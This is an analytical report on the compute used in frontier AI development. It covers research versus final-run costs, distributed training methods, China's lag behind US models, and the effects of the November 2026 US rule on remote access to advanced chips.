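The exact shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure covers only rented computing, not the machines it owns. For reinforcement learning, the article's text gives a utilization of 5 to 20%, but its appendix gives 1 to 10%, a difference that could change the estimated cost severalfold.

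The OpenAI estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some research costs over. It also assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the assumed prices, that run could have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

Denain and Wu also measured spending, not operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Still, their figures would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

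If the same shares applied to DeepSeek-V3, all the research behind it, including the final run, would have taken 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,400 to 3,300 chips running for a year. A large Chinese company could easily supply that much computing, but it is several times what the popular cost figure implies.

A follower should be able to skip some of this research, since others have already found what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and such wide uncertainty, the comparison can't show how much a follower saves.

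### What it takes to develop a method

A country that copies methods usually has to adapt them, as DeepSeek did for the H800 and Moonshot did when Muon became unstable. How much compute does this kind of research need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper and estimated the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. But some of those nine needed a lot of hardware to test. One method for splitting a model across a cluster required the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s.

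Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Both grew faster than the computing power a dollar buys, which improves about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett also found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the speed of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

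His count weights every innovation equally, however much compute it saves. The Chinchilla rule and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts each took more than 10²³ operations to develop, far above the caps that would still have allowed half the innovations on his list. But even 10²³ operations would have taken V3's cluster less than two days. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what V3's training took.

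That total understates the compute used for the research, because papers mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests of a method at scale. DeepSeek's five entries add up to about a sixth of V3's training compute, whereas the shares that Denain and Wu found imply that companies spend three to nine times as much on other research as on their final runs. Failures, tests at larger scale and data generation may account for much of the difference. Barnett's hardware estimates are also incomplete, covering only 23 of the 36 innovations and none of DeepSeek's five.

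He points out, though, that researchers with less compute could run smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier, so the real minimum may be lower than the published experiments suggest. His data also leave out post-training and everything closed companies have not published.

If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that use substantial compute would need about 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy a cluster like V3's for more than two weeks. A leading Chinese company could run many such projects, but a country with a few hundred chips could not. So Barnett's results support the claim fairly well for China's ability to develop and adapt methods, but they don't show whether China has enough compute for a frontier training run.

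### Why the chips must work together

Training a model takes much more memory than storing the finished one. Software usually keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its latest correction and two running averages. For V3's 671 billion parameters, that comes to 10.7 trillion bytes. An H800 holds 80 billion bytes, so this data would fill more than 130 of them, not counting intermediate results.

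The chips then have to exchange results constantly. Usually, several groups of chips each process different text, and the software combines their corrections before the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging full corrections over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take about eight days per step. At that rate, V3's roughly 235,000 training steps would take around 5,000 years. TechInformed reports that the network inside Microsoft's Fairwater data centres connects GPUs at 800 gigabits a second, more than 13,000 times as fast as the home connection.

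Slow links lower utilization by leaving chips idle. In *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, Simpson (2026) lists limited connections as one reason engineers had considered shared public supercomputers unsuitable for a model with about a trillion parameters.

Slow chips also make failures more likely over the course of a run:

expected failures = number of chips × hours / average hours between failures of one chip

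A chip half as fast needs twice as many hours for the same work, so the run has about twice as many failures. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole cluster, and larger clusters have failures more often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, ordinary training does useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if it can continue on the chips that still work. With 2.4 million chips, those figures drop to 18% and 40%.

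### How long does a run of 10²⁶ operations take?

The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times V3's training compute. The time for such a run is:

time = operations / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilization:

| Cluster | Operations per second | Time |
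|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H100s | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |

The smaller cluster has as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. If its utilization fell to 20%, the run would take almost eight years. Without that drop, and with a method that cut the compute tenfold, the smaller cluster could reach the same result in about five months and the larger one in three days.

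If methods improve 3-fold a year, a developer facing a 3.9-year run would finish sooner by waiting about 16 months and then training for 11 months with better methods. It would reach the same result after about 2.2 years in total, and it could use the chips for research while it waited.

Newer chips also shorten the run. In a demonstration, Nvidia trained a model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to the Russian report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 89 days. The same number of H100s at 40% utilization would take about eight months.

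### Can scattered chips do the work of one cluster?

If a country's chips are spread over many sites, published methods can help it use them together. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the total change:

shared change = average over all sites of (old parameters − new parameters)

The system uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues from there. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about a 500th as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step. The model learns slightly less from each operation because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

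Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, came from what its developers say is the largest training run over the internet so far (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, or one in 64, and saved the rest for later exchanges. Each value sent took 2 bits plus 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32 bits, so the participants sent 64 × 32/14 ≈ 146 times less data.

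The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Nobody trained an identical model in a single data centre, and the two models' training data differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training method reduced learning.

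Epoch AI roughly estimates that loss from smaller experiments with DiLoCo. Going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend held, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same result.

By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a seventh of V3's training compute. Its batch sizes and timings imply roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second with all 20 participants. At that pace, 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 years. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) cites the run as evidence that networks of independent contributors are catching up with the United States and China. The run is better evidence that training can work over slow connections than that such networks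 can gather enough chips.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can keep assembling chips at that rate, and doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

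A government or a large company would have an easier task, because it could connect a few big data centres with its own fibre. Microsoft has built such a network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as working on a single training job. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

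Google's newer version of DiLoCo also lets sites work at different speeds, which would suit a country with several generations of chips. A central program merges the sites' finished work without waiting for slow or broken sites. In Google's simulation, dividing 2.4 million chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful work from 40% to 86%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and matched the quality of training at one site. That model is far smaller than any frontier model.

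These methods weaken the argument that a country needs one giant cluster, but the country would still need as many chips in total, or slightly more. Each site also needs enough memory to hold a full copy of the model, unless the developer splits the model between sites, which requires them to communicate much more often.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, the model must first write long answers to learn from. It writes them one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read parameters and stored text from memory. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so writing the answers takes more GPU-hours than training on them. In INTELLECT-2, a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet, the machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that trained the model.

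This work is easier to spread across sites, because machines can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for the next version. But like serving users, it depends heavily on memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 can serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak speed. When Epoch AI checked its throughput model with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Even so, a country with older chips may be further behind in this work than peak speeds suggest.

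Companies disclosed a few figures on post-training compute for 2025. DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's. In July, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. By December, DeepSeek was using more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training.

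No leading American company has published a total for the compute it uses on reinforcement learning, so the evidence for 2026 is only indirect. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the industry's standard speed test for training hardware now includes reinforcement learning, using GRPO on a model with 397 billion parameters. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but doesn't say how much is for reinforcement learning.

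Early growth in reinforcement learning added fairly little to total compute. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of its pre-training compute needs only about 9% more compute overall, which a country short of chips can manage. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

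## How close have China's developers come, and with what hardware?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones for every part of frontier development, from trial runs to reinforcement learning. Even so, their best models have usually been less than a year behind.

### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

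The lag seems to have been shorter in early 2026. Epoch AI found that, since January, the most capable open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, in data that include models up to May. Epoch AI did not compare countries, but the highest-scoring open models in the data came from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu, so in practice the figure describes China's lag.

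Other measurements are less favourable. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. One estimate puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks, which may not reflect its general ability. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to mostly private tests in October, the gap between American and Chinese models widened.

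### Why the measures disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Epoch AI compares the frontier with whichever Chinese or open model is best at the time, while CAISI rated one model from one company. A country's best model can't be further behind than any single company's model, so Epoch AI's estimates of the gap will normally be smaller.

Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which puts Kimi five months behind. But GPT-5 came within 1.6 points of Kimi's score in August 2025, and measuring from its release puts Kimi more than eight months behind. A 1.6-point difference means very little, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.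 The ranges for recent American models are similarly wide and also extend further upward than downward. This suggests that the models share part of the error, and that the gap between them is known more precisely than their individual scores.

The frontier also moves in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, it hardly rose between August and mid-November 2025, then gained about nine points in five months. The open models were four months behind on average, but their average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months shows how long ago the frontier was at China's current level, while the gap in points shows how much better the American models are.

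Private tests are harder to train for, so the wider gap on Artificial Analysis's new index suggests that public benchmarks overstate Chinese models' abilities. The gap could also be wider because the new tests happen to cover work at which American models are stronger. All these measures use release dates, so they don't account for differences in how long companies hold finished models before release.

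China's developers generally trail the frontier by about six months, on a reasonable estimate, and four months is probably too short. The Hindustan Times also puts the lag at around six months.

### Where China's computing power comes from

Estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing power between 10 and 15%. Nearly a quarter of China's supply is remote access to chips in other countries, and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in the Hindustan Times. Together these provide about 44% of the supply, so lawful imports and Chinese-made chips must account for the rest.

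The second figure is rough because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. If both figures are approximately right, China's progress has depended heavily on leading foreign chips that its companies rented abroad or obtained illegally. That progress would then be far from an example of reaching the frontier without new hardware, even if "new hardware" means only leading foreign chips.

Companies differ a lot in where they get their computing power. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Observers believe Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have also stockpiled large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. Smaller companies such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu) have neither the stockpiles nor other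 profitable businesses to pay for them.

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government has effectively blocked imports to make companies use domestic alternatives. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and the government could let some in to ease a shortage.

### How far domestic chips can help

Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly from a low base. The broker Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

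Domestic chips can gain market share in China without the country gaining computing power. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units, of which 40 are domestic. If imports then fall from 60 to 5 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share rises from 40% to 89%, even though the total falls to 45. UBS presumably expects production to grow, but its forecast of market share alone doesn't show by how much.

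The Hindustan Times reports that SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity, is expanding slowly and can't produce the most advanced chips, largely because it has trouble getting high-end chipmaking tools. The newspaper also reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

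Training is harder for these chips than running finished models. Chinese companies have run models on domestic processors for some time but have mostly preferred Nvidia's for training, though this is starting to change. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* mentions reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship on Huawei chips, which it had tried and failed to do in 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Neither company has shown how such a model compares with one trained on Nvidia hardware. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at a level close to that of leading Western developers.

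### Less hardware, but never none added

No Chinese developer is known to have stayed near the frontier on a fixed stock of chips. Since 2022, Chinese companies have added H800s, H20s, Huawei's Ascend processors, rented capacity and smuggled chips. Their record shows that a country can stay fairly close to the frontier while adding less hardware than its rivals, but not whether it could do so without adding any.

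DeepSeek's 2025 models come closest to showing progress without new hardware, at least in terms of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1, released in January, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and V3.2, released in December, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. With only 5% more compute, DeepSeek raised its score from 139.3 to 144.6 in Epoch AI's data to December 2025. Better methods and data, perhaps with some help from other companies' models, evidently produced much of the gain.

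But DeepSeek fell further behind over the same months. R1 scored about 2 points below o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days later. V3.2 scored 9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two weeks earlier. The time lag also grew. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, but OpenAI's o3 had already passed V3.2's score seven and a half months before V3.2 came out.

The lag arithmetic predicts this result for a follower whose compute stays the same while the leader's grows. But this is only one company, and both scores have uncertainty ranges of 4 to 6 points. DeepSeek may also have added chips for experiments and for serving users, which wouldn't show up in the training figures. It increased its training compute again with V4.

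### Do Chinese developers get more out of each chip?

Some analysts claim that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. If that were a lasting advantage, it would make up for much of the chip shortage.

A scaling law predicts how well one training recipe works at different sizes. A model that does better than predicted has a better recipe, or better data, than the models used to fit the law. Its recipe may still be no better than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use now, and those companies mostly don't publish the compute figures needed to check.

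Epoch AI's data allow a rough check.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

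Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. But it came out nearly six months later, and methods improved for everyone in that time. If methods improve 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the delay explains a factor of about 1.7 to 3.0 of the difference in compute and leaves a factor of about 4 to 7 unexplained.

Comparing other models can just as easily give a different answer. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, but this is better evidence about Grok 4 than about China. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b make a better comparison, because they were released within two weeks of each other and took almost the same compute. Qwen3 scored 5 points higher, which favours the Chinese developer, although gpt-oss-120b is an open model and may not reflect how efficiently OpenAI trains its flagships.

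Part of the advantage also comes from following the leading developers, since catching up takes less compute than moving ahead. An American follower would have the same advantage.

A fourfold to sevenfold advantage would also nearly cancel the gap in national computing power, which is about the same size. Chinese models should then be roughly level with American ones, but they have trailed in every month since 2023. Either the advantage is smaller at the frontier, or the gap in compute per model between the leading American companies and their Chinese rivals is much wider than the national gap. The evidence suggests that the best Chinese developers use their compute very well, but it doesn't justify multiplying China's chips by five when estimating what it could do next.

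### The US rule on rented computing power

In November 2026 the US government restricted one of China's main sources of computing power. The restriction is the closest thing yet to a test of what Chinese developers can do with better methods and fewer chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Earlier rules controlled where companies could ship chips and who could own them. The new rule also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers both direct rental and access through an intermediary.

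The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, citing TechCrunch.

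At 40% utilization, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows research and the training of 2024-class models, but not the training of a frontier model.

A developer might try to rent several smaller clusters instead. The Bureau counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It isn't clear whether sites that train one model with DiLoCo would count as linked, since they exchange data only occasionally.

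The rule has some other important terms:

- The Bureau will decide on each application case by case, so this is a licence requirement and not a ban.
- Data centres that already provided such access must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue.
- An operator also needs a licence if it starts renting out chips in this way after buying them for another purpose.
- Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, is exempt.
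- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

The rule may not survive in its current form. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Bureau had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

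### What has happened since

The first reported consequences are mostly expectations. Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. A source who knows the company's operations told Reuters that capacity available in China couldn't make up the difference. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. The source estimated that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

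If Moonshot's new models are as far behind at release as before, doubling the time between releases from six months to twelve would put its best model about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before a new release. A company whose progress depended only on good methods would have no reason to expect such a slowdown. Moonshot is among the most skilled users of published methods, and it apparently doesn't expect them to make up for its shortage of chips within a year.

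The company has stepped up efforts to rent computing capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule applies worldwide, including in Europe, though the Bureau could grant licences. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Leases above the threshold would still need a licence, so this would help mainly if the Bureau approved them or didn't detect them.

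Larger companies also expect problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted to analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Wu said Alibaba's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements are more informative than anonymous reports because executives of listed companies have little reason to alarm their investors. Companies that only build applications on existing models have felt little effect from the shortage, according to Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI.

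### Separating the rule from the defences against distillation

Meanwhile, American developers were making their models harder to distil, which complicates the test. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. By late November it was behind schedule, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The source said Z.AI had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, and that the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

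The rule is very unlikely to have caused the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and existing providers have until February to get a licence. Either measure could explain any further delay. GLM-5.5 is also a large model, with about 3 trillion parameters, and large training runs are often late for other reasons.

If Kyle Chan's distinction holds, safeguards should mainly slow the updates between flagships, and a shortage of rented chips should mainly delay the flagships. Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than developers with their own chips if rented computing power matters most, but if distillation matters most, the companies that relied on it most should slow down, wherever their chips are. Release dates in 2027 will give only a rough idea of which matters most, because there are only a handful of companies to compare.

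### GLM-5.4 and the reuse of layers

Z.AI has also responded to the shortage with an algorithm. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. The release came days after the rule took effect, so Z.AI must have started the work earlier, when chips were already scarce.

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once. This design can send a token through some of the layers again, so the model processes it more deeply without storing more parameters.

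This saves memory but not arithmetic. By the earlier rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 3 trillion parameters requires at least 600 H800s just to hold the parameters and associated data, while a model with 750 billion requires at least 150. But a model that runs all its layers twice performs about twice as many operations per token. The method therefore suits a developer whose chips have slow links or too little memory, and helps less when the limit is the total number of operations. Z.AI also avoided a new pre-training run by building on an existing model.

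It is too early to say how well reusing layers works. Z.AI's supporting experiments were small, and the optimizer studies showed how unreliable small-scale gains can be. No independent tests of GLM-5.4 had appeared by early December. Even if it matches larger models on selected benchmarks, the design may not make up for their extra parameters in general. Z.AI still planned to build the larger GLM-5.5, so it evidently doesn't regard reusing layers as a full replacement for size.

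### How much could the compute gap change?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how different American policies would affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the government strictly enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The estimated gap in 2030 also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

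The table also shows the lag that each gap would imply in the earlier example, where methods improve 3-fold and the leader's compute grows 5-fold each year.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth of Chinese chips | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American providers | 7× (9 months) | 5× (7 months) | 3× (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12× (11 months) | 17× (13 months) | 5× (7 months) |

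Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6× to 12×. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that China would keep about 56% of its supply if all rented and smuggled computing power disappeared, which would widen a 6× gap to about 11× (6 / 0.56).

The lags are only illustrative, since growth rates will probably change before 2030 and national totals don't determine the size of any one training run. Still, they suggest that even doubling the gap adds only about three months to the lag. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios, because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation and influence within the White House keeps shifting.

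### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, think a lead of months could matter a great deal because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If this process soon speeds up sharply, the country ahead at that moment could greatly extend its lead. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, the United States could also slow its own development for the sake of safety only if China slowed too.

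Opponents of strict controls, among them Nvidia's Jensen Huang, regard self-improvement as another step in normal development. They argue that such controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, and that selling or renting it American chips would keep it dependent. Some people in the Chinese industry agree that the controls encourage domestic chipmaking. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen told AFP that the latest measures were close to a "total lockdown" in the short term, but also a huge boost to the switch to domestic chips. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, thinks the switch will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

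More sales of American chips would not necessarily keep China dependent on them. Its government has kept out H200s that the United States was willing to sell, so it is pursuing self-reliance whether or not American chips are available.

The controls probably speed up the software for China's domestic chips more than their manufacture. Cutting off Nvidia brings Chinese chipmakers more orders, but SMIC and CXMT are short of tools and usable output, and more orders don't directly solve either problem. Engineers who have to train on Huawei's or Alibaba's chips, however, will fix software problems that they could previously avoid by using Nvidia's.

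Rhodium Group's numbers also put a rough limit on the effect by 2030. Suppose Chinese chip production grows quickly only because of strict enforcement, and would grow slowly under the more permissive policy. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Even on this generous assumption, faster self-reliance would only cancel out the effect of the controls by that date, after several years of a larger gap. After 2030 the comparison could turn in China's favour, because it would have a much larger chip industry of its own.
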